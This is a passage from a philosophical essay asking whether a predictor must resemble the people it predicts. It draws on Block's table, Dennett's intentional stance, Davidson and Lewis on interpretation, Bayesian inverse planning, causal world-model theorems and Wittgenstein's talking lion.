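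McDermott describes a way to fill in the table without anyone imagining the replies, starting from a hypothetical computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. Compilers are programs that can rewrite other programs to run faster, for example by replacing a repeated instruction with several copies written out in a row. Enough rewriting of this kind would turn an hour of the Aunt Bertha model into Block's table. McDermott sees no step at which the program would lose whatever mental states it started with, so he thinks nobody can dismiss the table as mindless. That doesn't follow, since removing sand from a heap grain by grain eventually leaves no heap, even though no single step obviously destroys it. But he is right that the table's accuracy could come entirely from a model of a mind.

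He also gives an example of how a program could be smaller than Block's table. Suppose the other party types that his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine to recall his name. The table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name, while a program that stores the name in one place needs only one copy. Any predictor small enough to exist has to save space like this all the time, by keeping track of only the differences that matter.

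### Two meanings of "simulate"

Block also considers machines that calculate a person's replies instead of looking them up. One computes the path of every elementary particle in the person's body, another computes the state of every neuron, and a third applies a complete psychological theory. These machines simulate people the way meteorologists simulate storms, by starting from a description and calculating what happens next. Emulation is a clearer word for this, because simulation theorists apply the word "simulation" to using one's own mind as the model. An emulator needs an extremely detailed description of Frank, which his friend can do without, but it doesn't have to be anything like him.

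An alien that thought nothing like a human could therefore emulate Frank, given a good enough scan of his brain and a big enough computer. The human-like part would be in the model the alien ran. People who believe that only human-like machinery can predict a human could accept this, since the emulation would go through the same functional states as Frank. But they would then be claiming only that a predictor has to build something human-like, not that it has to be human-like itself.

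The alien might not understand what it had predicted. Block imagines a robot double of someone, with a tiny person in its head who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing the original's psychology. When somebody asks the robot who its favorite philosopher is, the tiny person works out that the original would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. An alien that emulated Frank particle by particle could likewise predict the movement of his legs without realizing that he wanted a beer. It could rerun the emulation under different conditions to learn what he wanted, but that would take additional work.

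If the alien predicts Frank by emulating him, it is running a human mind or something very close to one, so its success wouldn't show that an outside model could work. Ruling out an outside model would require arguing that there is no easier way to predict Frank than to emulate him.

### Computational irreducibility

One such argument relies on an idea that the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced in the 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. The days of the week are reducible. We can work out which day it will be in a million days without counting, because a million divided by seven leaves a remainder of one, so it will be the same day of the week as tomorrow. Wolfram's best-known example of an irreducible process is Rule 30, which starts with a row of black and white cells and determines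 each cell in the next row from the three nearest cells above it. The pattern is so irregular that Wolfram conjectured there is no real shortcut to finding the color of a cell a million rows down.

If human thought is computationally irreducible, a predictor has to take about as many steps as the brain does. But it wouldn't have to take the same steps or be made like a human. The cellular automaton Rule 30, for example, produces the same pattern on a computer chip and on squared paper.

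Whether a system is irreducible also depends on how much detail a prediction needs. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible cellular automata become predictable at the level of large-scale patterns. Something similar seems true of people. There may be no shortcut to predicting which of Frank's neurons will fire next, but a friend who knows about the tram, his brother and the rain can predict in a second or two that he'll turn back for his car. Simulation theorists can hardly deny that this is a shortcut, since on their account the friend simulates Frank's afternoon in that time.

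Some behavior may be irreducible even at this level of detail. There may be no quick way to predict the answer a mathematician will reach after a year of work without solving the problem, but the predictor can solve it by its own methods, as the calculator did with Nichols's sum. A choice that a stray memory could tip is harder to predict, though an emulator whose scan contained a small error would also fail to predict it. Nobody has shown how much human behavior is irreducible at the level of detail people care about, but people's everyday success at predicting each other suggests that a lot of it isn't.

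### What a predictor has to keep track of

If a predictor can leave out most of what happens inside Frank, what must it keep? Conant and Ashby (1970) made an early attempt at a general answer with the good regulator theorem, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. They concluded that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated," meaning it has the same structure. Many people have taken this to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

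The theorem itself supports much less. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state in one fixed way, without randomizing. The response could be the same in every state. For example, someone who wants a dark room can keep the shutters closed in both sun and rain. This simple rule works perfectly, but it isn't a model of the weather in any useful sense. The theorem also measures success by how little the outcome varies, so a regulator could do well by keeping the outcome constantly terrible.

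A more useful answer comes from computational mechanics, which studies how much of a process's past matters to its future. In *Requisite Complexity*, the physicist James Crutchfield uses it to reinterpret Conant and Ashby's article. The field's central idea is the causal state, a set of histories that all give the same odds for everything that could happen next.

Suppose that when Frank doesn't owe anyone a drink, he tosses a fair coin to decide whether to spend the evening at the café. If he goes, a friend buys him a beer, and Frank always returns the next evening to buy one back. Then he tosses the coin again. His neighbor knows nothing about the coin or the beers, but she writes down which evenings he goes out.

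| Evenings out in a row since Frank last stayed home | Chance that he goes out tonight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 |

Once Frank has stayed home at least once, every possible history in the neighbor's diary falls into one of two causal states, depending on whether he has been out an even or odd number of evenings in a row, counting zero as even. He owes someone a beer only when the number is odd. If the neighbor treats odd and even runs alike, she must assign the same probability to both and will be wrong about at least one. For instance, if she looks only at the previous evening, her best estimate after an evening out is 3/4, which is never the true chance.

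She doesn't need to remember much. Each debt-free evening has a one-in-two chance of leading to a debt, and each debt lasts until the following evening, so Frank owes a beer on a third of evenings. The average information in knowing whether he owes one is:

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

That is slightly less information than the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The neighbor could keep track of it by moving a pebble from one pocket to the other whenever Frank goes out, and returning it to the first pocket whenever he stays home. Frank keeps track through a sense of obligation. The pebble has to change pockets when his obligation changes, but the two need have nothing else in common. The diary doesn't reveal that Frank feels obliged, because a man with a superstition about odd numbers could produce the same diary.

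What the neighbor has to track also depends on what she wants to predict. If she only has to say whether Frank will go out, not how likely it is, she can throw away the pebble, say yes every evening, and be right two-thirds of the time. Knowing about his debts wouldn't improve her score, since she would be certain on a third of evenings and have to guess on the rest.

### Predicting people when conditions change

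The neighbor's pebble and the software that uses only Frank's past visits can both fail when his circumstances change. Richens and Everitt proved what a predictor must have learned if it can handle such changes.

Richens and Everitt studied an agent that observes some facts about its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Someone can change the environment by altering any of its variables, or by choosing at random among several alterations, and the agent knows what the change is. They showed that if the agent makes the best decision under every such change, a causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from its decisions. The model covers every variable that influences the payoff, including ones the agent can't observe, and specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction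 is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

A simple bet illustrates how decisions can reveal such knowledge. Suppose that Frank is certain to go into the café if he hears that the beer is free, but only his friend knows how likely he is to go in if he hears that the tram has stopped. Call that probability a. An experimenter arranges for Frank to hear the tram news with probability q and the news about free beer otherwise, then asks the friend to bet on whether he'll go in. The chance that he will is:

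qa + (1 − q)

The friend should bet that Frank will go in as long as this probability is more than 1/2. If she switches her bet when q reaches 0.625, then 0.625a + 0.375 = 0.5, so a must be 0.2. The experimenter has learned from her bets alone that the tram news leaves Frank with a 20 percent chance of going in. Richens and Everitt's proof similarly involves finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches.

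Their theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, so it can apply to betting on Frank's behavior but not to talking to him. The best decision must also depend on what the environment is like, and the theorem excludes a few environments whose probabilities cancel out exactly. The most demanding condition is that the agent cope with changes to every relevant variable. For Frank, these would include direct changes to his beliefs and thirst as well as to the weather. An outside model that could handle all of them would have to contain information about how his beliefs and thirst combine to produce his actions, even if nobody had labeled it as such. No person can predict others that reliably, and models trained on human data also fail on some new tasks. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can cope with fewer changes to have learned less complete causal models.

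A sequel, *General agents contain world models* by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), deals with agents whose actions do affect their environment. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals that may require up to n steps in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that a particular action leads from one state to another, with an error of no more than:

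√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an event happens half the time and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle 51-step goals. Lowering that bound to 0.01 requires 5,001-step goals. The method again gives the agent a choice, this time between two ways to succeed. One requires an action to have a certain result at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other requires that result more than k times. The agent's first move shows which is more likely.

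Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern its next step may not need to learn any of these probabilities. Goals that take several steps create the need for a model. If other people are part of the environment, as they are for a negotiator, the model has to include how they respond to the agent's actions. But the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain this information. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan.

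The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the agent must now do more than half as well as the best possible one. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals referring to the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

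A predictor that only has to get a person's visible behavior right must keep track of whatever affects that behavior, including any hidden beliefs and desires that do. If Frank has a secret wish that never affects anything he does, a perfect predictor of his actions could contain no information about it.

These results support a limited version of the claim that a predictor must share Frank's functional states. The predictor needs some state that changes when a relevant state of Frank's changes, just as the neighbor's pebble changes pockets when Frank's debts change. The results don't show that it must go through the same processes as Frank or share his feelings.

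### Would a good enough model be a person?

In a 2008 essay, *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that a powerful AI might predict people by running models so detailed that the models were themselves people. It could then create and delete enormous numbers of them while working out what humans want. McDermott wonders in a footnote whether it would be ethical to create a model of a person, run it for an hour to take a test, reset it, repeat this a few times and then throw it away.

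Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test, which he called a nonperson predicate, that could establish that a program is definitely not a person. The test could fail to clear many harmless programs, but it must never clear one that is a person. Such a test might be possible without a full theory of what makes something a person, and it would be useful if it cleared some programs that were good at predicting people. The neighbor's pebble should pass easily, while an emulation of every neuron in Frank's brain should not pass.

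Block doubts that even a detailed emulation would think. He suggests that a robot could simulate someone's thoughts "without itself thinking those thoughts," though he admits that his argument is incomplete. In a footnote, he says that some such systems can justifiably be called unintelligent because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours. If he's right, whether a predictor is a person depends on how it works inside, so accuracy alone can't settle the question. An AI that could predict people well with outside models might avoid creating anyone. If emulation were the only method accurate enough, the AI might have to either create a second Frank or give up predicting him.

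## Predicting people by interpreting them as rational

Emulating Frank's brain would take an enormous computer and a scan that nobody can make. His friends predict him far more easily by assuming that he will do something sensible given what he wants and knows. Dennett, who raised the objection about the suspension bridge, calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. The stance doesn't specify any mechanism inside the predictor, so an outsider might be able to use it too.

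Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares it with two other stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction may fail if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium. The intentional stance has four steps:

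1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to desire, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett's working rule is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Frank has walked past the Central Café for years, so he believes it sells beer. He could also have learned the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers there, but he doesn't care about that ratio, so he has no belief about it. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. For example, Frank may wrongly think the café is open because a neighbor told him so and he knows she is usually right.

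The third step starts with familiar desires, such as survival, food, comfort, entertainment and the absence of pain. It adds desires for whatever the agent believes will help it get these things. Highly specific desires, such as wanting a two-egg mushroom omelet with a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, are hard to attribute to anyone who hasn't expressed them in words.

Because Dennett's rule covers only relevant truths, a predictor who follows it still faces the frame problem. The intentional stance also tends to narrow the possibilities without picking one. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen legal moves are reasonable, and a player who assumes the opponent is rational can ignore the rest.

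### The Martians

Robert Nozick suggested an objection that Dennett turned into a story. Martians arrive who know physics so well that they can predict human beings particle by particle. They know days in advance where the Dow Jones index will close, without ever having thought of anyone on Wall Street as wanting or believing anything. Nozick worried that people might then count as believers only to observers who can't do the physics.

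Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But the market would have reacted in the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if another broker had placed it. If the Martians don't see that, they have missed a pattern in the world.

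He then imagines a prediction contest. A Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs. Gardner answer her telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including a slowdown at an intersection five miles away that prevents a collision. The Earthling's success would look like magic to anyone who didn't know about the intentional stance.

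Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data bit by bit, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. For example, a picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits, while stating the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots are misprinted, listing them adds about 90 bits, since ten bits can identify any of the 900 positions, and the rule plus this list is still shorter than the dot-by-dot description. On this view, beliefs and desires belong to a short description of human behavior that is useful despite its errors.

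The Martians may not have to miss this pattern. They could calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialed with his other hand, and find that the market would have done the same thing. If they grouped all the movements with the same consequences, they would have something very close to the category "ordering 500 shares," much as Frank's neighbor could sort Frank's evenings into two causal states without knowing about his debts. Dennett might say that the Martians had then adopted the intentional stance under another name. If so, they could adopt it without being anything like us physically.

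Dennett points out that his own story is flawed, because a Martian who competes against an Earthling already treats the Earthling as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. Dennett concludes that the Martians might not apply the concepts of belief and desire to us but must have them, because beings who theorize and communicate must think of themselves in those terms. So an outsider who uses the stance must, like us, be an agent that can think of itself as one, which is a much weaker requirement than having a human mind. The Martians would still have to learn what people notice and what they want, such as wine with dinner, but they could learn this by watching.

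### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

The Earthling already understood English. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin without knowing what a speaker's words mean or what the speaker believes, a problem he called radical interpretation. It developed from W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment about a linguist who has to translate a remote tribe's language without a dictionary or an interpreter.

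Suppose the customers at a café speak a language nobody else knows, and whenever it rains they agree with the sentence "Plova." The sentence might mean that it's raining, or that the sun is out, if the customers are always wrong about the weather. An interpreter has to know what they believe to learn what they mean, and vice versa. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) explains that Davidson breaks this circle by holding belief steady while studying meaning. The interpreter assumes that the customers are mostly right about things like rain, and works out the meanings from there.

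This assumption is called the principle of charity. Siantonas (2023) traces the name to a 1959 article by N. L. Wilson, who applied the principle only to names. Wilson's character Charles makes five statements about someone he calls Caesar. Four are true of Julius Caesar, but the fifth is that Caesar married Boudica. Wilson takes "Caesar" to refer to Julius Caesar, since this makes the largest number of Charles's statements true. Davidson extended charity to a speaker's beliefs and language as a whole. According to Lander University's philosophy site, his interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought and assumes the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances. For Davidson, an interpreter has to be charitable, because otherwise she couldn't identify any beliefs at all.

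Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts with an interpreter who resembles Dennett's Martians. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the charge of every particle in his body, and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis isn't proposing a practical method. He wants to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, and he suggests that they do so through six principles:

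- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, with allowances for his evidence and training.
- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly in their language, and expect this of one another.
- **Generativity:** A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
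- **Manifestation:** His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

Lewis thought Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his life history and everything he does, and only then the meanings of his words. He admitted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he didn't believe that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved they could, he would conclude that he had left out a principle.

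### What an interpreter has to share

Lewis is frank that what Karl "ought" to believe means what we think he ought to believe. "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" he asks. His improved version of charity doesn't require Karl to agree with us, though. It requires a single method of learning from evidence, M, and a single set of basic values, V, that fit both Karl and ourselves at least approximately:

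M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs, and M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires, and V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires

This likeness concerns only inputs and outputs, so Karl and his interpreter could reach the same beliefs from the same evidence by entirely different steps. Even this likeness might be unnecessary if the interpreter can find an M and a V that fit other people and then apply them to Karl.

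Lewis's later view makes that seem reasonable. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. If a hardware state normally means that register 17 contains a particular number in that model, it means the same in a defective unit, even if it has unusual effects there. Similarly, what Karl believes depends on the interpretation that works best for his kind as a whole. The relevant comparison is therefore between Karl and other humans, which a Martian could make.

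In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as a rival to charity. It holds that an interpreter should take the connections among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings to be as similar to our own as possible. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man actually drinking a martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and he happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who only maximized true beliefs would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would reach the more plausible conclusion that Paul means the man in front of him and has made a mistake anyone might make.

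The example counts against Wilson's kind of charity more than Davidson's or Lewis's. Davidson's interpreter asks what she would be responding to in Paul's place, and Lewis says we should attribute to Karl the errors we would have made given his evidence. All three would probably agree about the party.

These principles still require different things of an interpreter. To attribute as many true beliefs as possible to a speaker, she needs accurate beliefs of her own about rain, glasses and philosophers. To look for consistency, she needs norms of reasoning. To apply the principle of humanity, she needs to know how people get from what they see and want to what they believe and do. Someone like Paul can find this out by imagining arriving at the party, so the principle fits well with simulation. But an interpreter who had learned from observation that people judge drinks by their glasses would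 reach the same answer. The principle requires her to know how people's thoughts are connected, whether or not her own are connected in the same way.

Relying on oneself also has a drawback, which Fodor and Lepore illustrate with a three-year-old in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* The child hears Smith talk about the analytic/synthetic distinction and realizes that Smith has beliefs about it that he, the child, can't understand. This seems entirely possible. But if attributing a belief to Smith meant saying that he was in the state that would normally lead the child to utter certain words, the child's thought would contradict itself, since no state would normally lead the child to utter those words. An outsider who could attribute only the beliefs it might express itself would have the same problem with us. Jack did not have this problem, since he predicted Pam's beliefs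 about kongs without understanding them.

### Are people rational enough?

An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. People regularly fall short of this. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s), Stich (2011) argues that the intentional stance can't describe them when they do. In one of his examples, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgets to allow for an asteroid he can see through the window. In another, a man who is allergic to chocolate buys a chocolate bar and eats it, knowing he will have painful hives for a week.

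Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The first is to keep the ideal of rationality when a prediction fails, and suppose instead that the person hadn't heard the news or cared more about something than we realized. If no such change helps, we give up on the intentional stance and look for a fault in the person's design. Stich objects that people don't do this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat him.

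Dennett's other reply is to treat perfect rationality as a starting point and revise it downward. He grants that people learn a great deal from experience about what others tend to believe and want, but insists that this knowledge is added to a framework of norms. Stich likes this reply better, but he doesn't think the norms play any role. He thinks we measure others "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves."

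He supports this with two cases. Oscar is a safety engineer who fails to prevent an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that would have warned him, but nobody could have known this until a professor proved a new theorem six months later. Otto's simpler job includes ordering an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes, and Otto doesn't order one. He says that he had memorized the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Both men fall short of ideal rationality. We excuse Oscar but suspect Otto of hiding something, because we can't imagine ourselves failing as he says he did.

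Dennett also suggested that natural selection would make creatures mostly rational, since false beliefs have no survival value. But an animal that gets sick once and then avoids every food resembling what it ate may survive very well, even though most of its beliefs about what is poisonous are false.

In *True Believers*, Dennett accepts that nobody is perfectly rational and adds that, when someone is confused or self-deceived, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. This could be right about whether the man with the allergy believed, while chewing, that the chocolate would make him ill. It doesn't help much with Stich's lemonade seller, because we know what went wrong there and can predict that the boy will make similar mistakes with other sums.

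Psychologists have found many errors that neither logic nor introspection would have led them to expect, and *Rationality and Charity* (1983) argues that psychologists can have good reasons to interpret their subjects as irrational. Stich's cases show how people judge one another, but a predictor with enough data on human mistakes wouldn't need to find Oscar's failure easier to imagine than Otto's if it knew that Oscar's was more common.

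### Inverse planning

Before he wrote about interpretation, Davidson had used rationality assumptions more modestly. According to Lee's *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* (2010), he treated them as a practical convenience in his early experiments on decision-making with Patrick Suppes. Physicists similarly begin by assuming that a surface has no friction. Inverse planning, the method whose computing time Zeppi and Blokpoel studied, partly relaxes the assumption of rationality by supposing that people usually, but not always, choose the best action.

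The method combines two formulas. Bayes's rule gives the probability that a person has goal g after an observer sees them take action a:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

P(g) is the probability the observer gave to the goal beforehand, and P(a | g) is the probability that someone with that goal would take that action. The sum runs over every possible goal g′. The second formula supplies P(a | g) by assuming that people are noisily rational:

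P(a | g) = exp(β Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, g))

Q(a, g) is how good action a is for someone with goal g, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over every available action a′. β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably people choose well. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always taking the best action.

Suppose Frank is walking toward a fork in the road, and an observer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he is going to the café and a 30 percent chance that he is going to his brother's. The café is two minutes away by the left road and four by the right. His brother's house is five minutes away by the left road and three by the right. If each minute of walking counts as −1 and β is 1, the chance that Frank would turn right on his way to his brother's is:

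exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.88

The chance that he would turn right on his way to the café is about 0.12. Frank turns right, so the probability that he is going to his brother's becomes:

(0.88 × 0.3) / (0.88 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.7) ≈ 0.76

The answer depends heavily on how rational the observer takes Frank to be.

| β | Chance that Frank takes the quicker road to his goal | Chance that he is going to his brother's, once he turns right |
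|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 54% |
| 1 | 88% | 76% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The online essay *Humans interpreting humans* warns that modelers who make choices like this project their own views of human rationality onto the person. Tuning an image classifier is different because the right answers are known.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum compared an inverse planning model with human judgments in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). Participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch among food trucks, some of them hidden behind a building. In one animation, the student walks past a Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People tend to conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't there. The model's estimates of what the student wanted closely matched the participants', and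 its estimates of what he had believed matched fairly well. A version of the model that assumed the student always knew where every truck was did much worse, as Grandy would have expected of an interpreter who attributes too many true beliefs.

The student was a cartoon, so the experiment couldn't test whether people's inferences about his mind were correct. It supports the idea that people interpret actions by assuming the actor is roughly rational. Whether that assumption leads to correct inferences about real people depends partly on the kinds of mistakes they make. A low β represents mistakes as random noise, but many human mistakes are systematic.

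In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built two systematic failings, false beliefs and temptation, into such a model. They represented temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward worth u that is t minutes away has a present value of u / (1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Suppose Frank values a beer at 6 and dinner with his brother at 10, and his k is 1. The café that sells the beer is ten minutes away, and his brother's house is four minutes beyond it.

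| Where Frank is | Present value of the beer | Present value of the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 |
| At the café door | 6/1 = 6 | 10/5 = 2 |

A man sets out for dinner but ends up having a beer. An observer who allowed only for random noise in his choices would probably conclude that he prefers beer, while one who allowed for temptation could infer that he values the dinner more. When Evans and his colleagues showed people similar observations, those people also explained some of the choices as systematic departures from the best one.

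More recent models also represent limits on thinking. Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas (2024) estimated how much computation people put into a decision, and their estimates for chess players were related to the players' skill. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) instead simulated observers whose own thinking was limited.

These models can represent a tempted or tired person without being tempted or tired themselves. A Martian who had never wanted a beer could estimate k from enough human choices and predict that Frank will stop at the café. But it would first have to think of temptation as a possibility, which was easier for human modelers because they had given in to it themselves. Even then, the choices alone may not be enough, since the same behavior can fit different combinations of values and biases.

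How far assuming rationality can substitute for being like the person you are predicting therefore depends on the situation. If Frank wants a beer and only one road leads to the café, anyone who knows this can predict his route, however their own mind works. If he has several sensible options, the predictor has to know more about his tastes. If he is likely to make a mistake, the predictor has to know which mistakes people make, either from being prone to them or from having studied people who are. For example, a good arithmetic teacher can predict the mistakes of Stich's six-year-old lemonade seller better than another six-year-old could.

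## Understanding minds whose way of life is not ours

The arithmetic teacher has studied children's mistakes, but she also grew up among people who count, trade and give change. An outsider with a completely different way of life might find even the lemonade stand puzzling. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein famously wrote of this difficulty, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it."

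Philosophers disagree about what Wittgenstein meant when he said that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (Schroeder, 2018) compares their readings. Some zoologists took the remark as a claim about lions and replied that they understand cats perfectly well. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought Wittgenstein meant that lions live too differently from us for any noise they made to count as speech, so the talking lion in a fairy tale is a person in the shape of a lion. Hanjo Glock thought he meant that even if lions had a language of growls and roars, we could never learn it.

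Behind the last two readings is an idea from Wittgenstein's later work, that words have meaning because people use them in shared activities and react to them in similar ways. One of his examples is a series of numbers that begins 1, 5, 11, 19. Most people who see a pattern say that 29 comes next, because the gaps grow by two each time. The formula n² + n − 1 produces this series, but so does a stranger one, up to a point:

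n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

Another rule gives the same first four numbers and then 53, and the examples alone don't exclude it. People can teach each other series like this because nearly all of them find the same continuation natural. A creature that found 53 natural would learn something else from the same lesson, though after watching enough lessons it could work out that humans say 29.

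Schroeder reads the lion remark differently, as an attack on the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on in their mind. In Wittgenstein's manuscript, the next remark is that we wouldn't necessarily understand someone even if he expressed everything within him. When a male lion takes over a pride, he may kill the cubs his predecessor fathered. If he announced this beforehand, we would find him no less alien. A biologist could explain that lionesses who lose their cubs are soon ready to mate again, but the lion needn't know that, so it wouldn't come out in anything he said.

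Wittgenstein makes the same point about people. A traveler can master the language of a strange country and still not understand the people who live there. "We can't find our feet with them," he writes. In a private note from 1948, he gives the example of how Europeans see Englishwomen.

Understanding people takes more than predicting them. Schroeder recalls a Monty Python sketch in which a salesman puts a bag over his head whenever someone says "mattress." His customers can predict this perfectly, but it makes no sense to them. We may even see that someone's behavior is a reasonable way to get what they want and still not understand them, if what they want seems bizarre. Schroeder says that understanding someone in the most demanding sense means being able to imagine doing the same oneself, which requires similar tastes and attitudes. For example, a person who finds a remark childish can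 recognize that it is meant to be funny but be unable to play along.

This kind of understanding does require two minds to be alike in some way. But people often lack it with one another, as Wittgenstein did with Englishwomen, so an alien that lacked it with us would be no worse off in this respect than he was.

### Forms of life

Philosophers often say that the lion has a different *form of life*, meaning roughly the whole pattern of activities and shared reactions in which a language is used. Wittgenstein used the term only five times in *Philosophical Investigations* and never defined it, so readers still argue about whether it refers to biology or culture.

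Wittgenstein's writing supports both a cultural and a biological reading of "form of life." He first used the term in 1936, in place of the word "culture." But he also wrote that giving orders, asking questions and telling stories belong to our natural history as much as walking and eating do, which suggests that all humans share one form of life. The philosopher Stanley Cavell concluded that the term has both a biological and an ethnological sense. That seems the best answer, since most of what people do is both biological and cultural. Frank gets thirsty because he is an animal, and he buys his friend a beer the next evening because he grew up with that custom.

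A traveler in a foreign country has to learn new customs but already knows about thirst, pain, sleep and looking after babies. An alien might know none of these things from its own life. People's success at learning other cultures is therefore only weak evidence that an alien could learn ours.

### Understanding a society from within

The British philosopher Peter Winch applied Wittgenstein's ideas to the study of society. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), he argued that observers can't understand what people are doing without grasping the concepts those people use. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, give the example of war. A description that covered only the physical fighting, and left out concepts such as an enemy and a chain of command, would make war unintelligible.

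In a 1964 article, Winch discussed the Azande of central Africa. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had lived with them and described how they consult an oracle by giving poison to a chicken, asking a question, and seeing whether the chicken dies. Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande reasoned well but that their beliefs about witches and oracles were false. Winch objected to treating their magic as failed science and, as *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) recounts, saw it as a way of dealing with misfortune. In a passage quoted in the online *Synopsis of Winch*, he says we have no category like the Zande category of magic, and "the onus is on us to extend our understanding" to make room for it.

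Evans-Pritchard's account of the Azande shows how an interpreter can go wrong. The Azande believe that sons inherit witchcraft from their fathers and that an autopsy can prove a man was a witch. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so are all the men in his clan. He reports that the Azande see the point of this argument but don't accept its conclusion. Winch thought that a European who pressed it on them had misunderstood what their beliefs were for.

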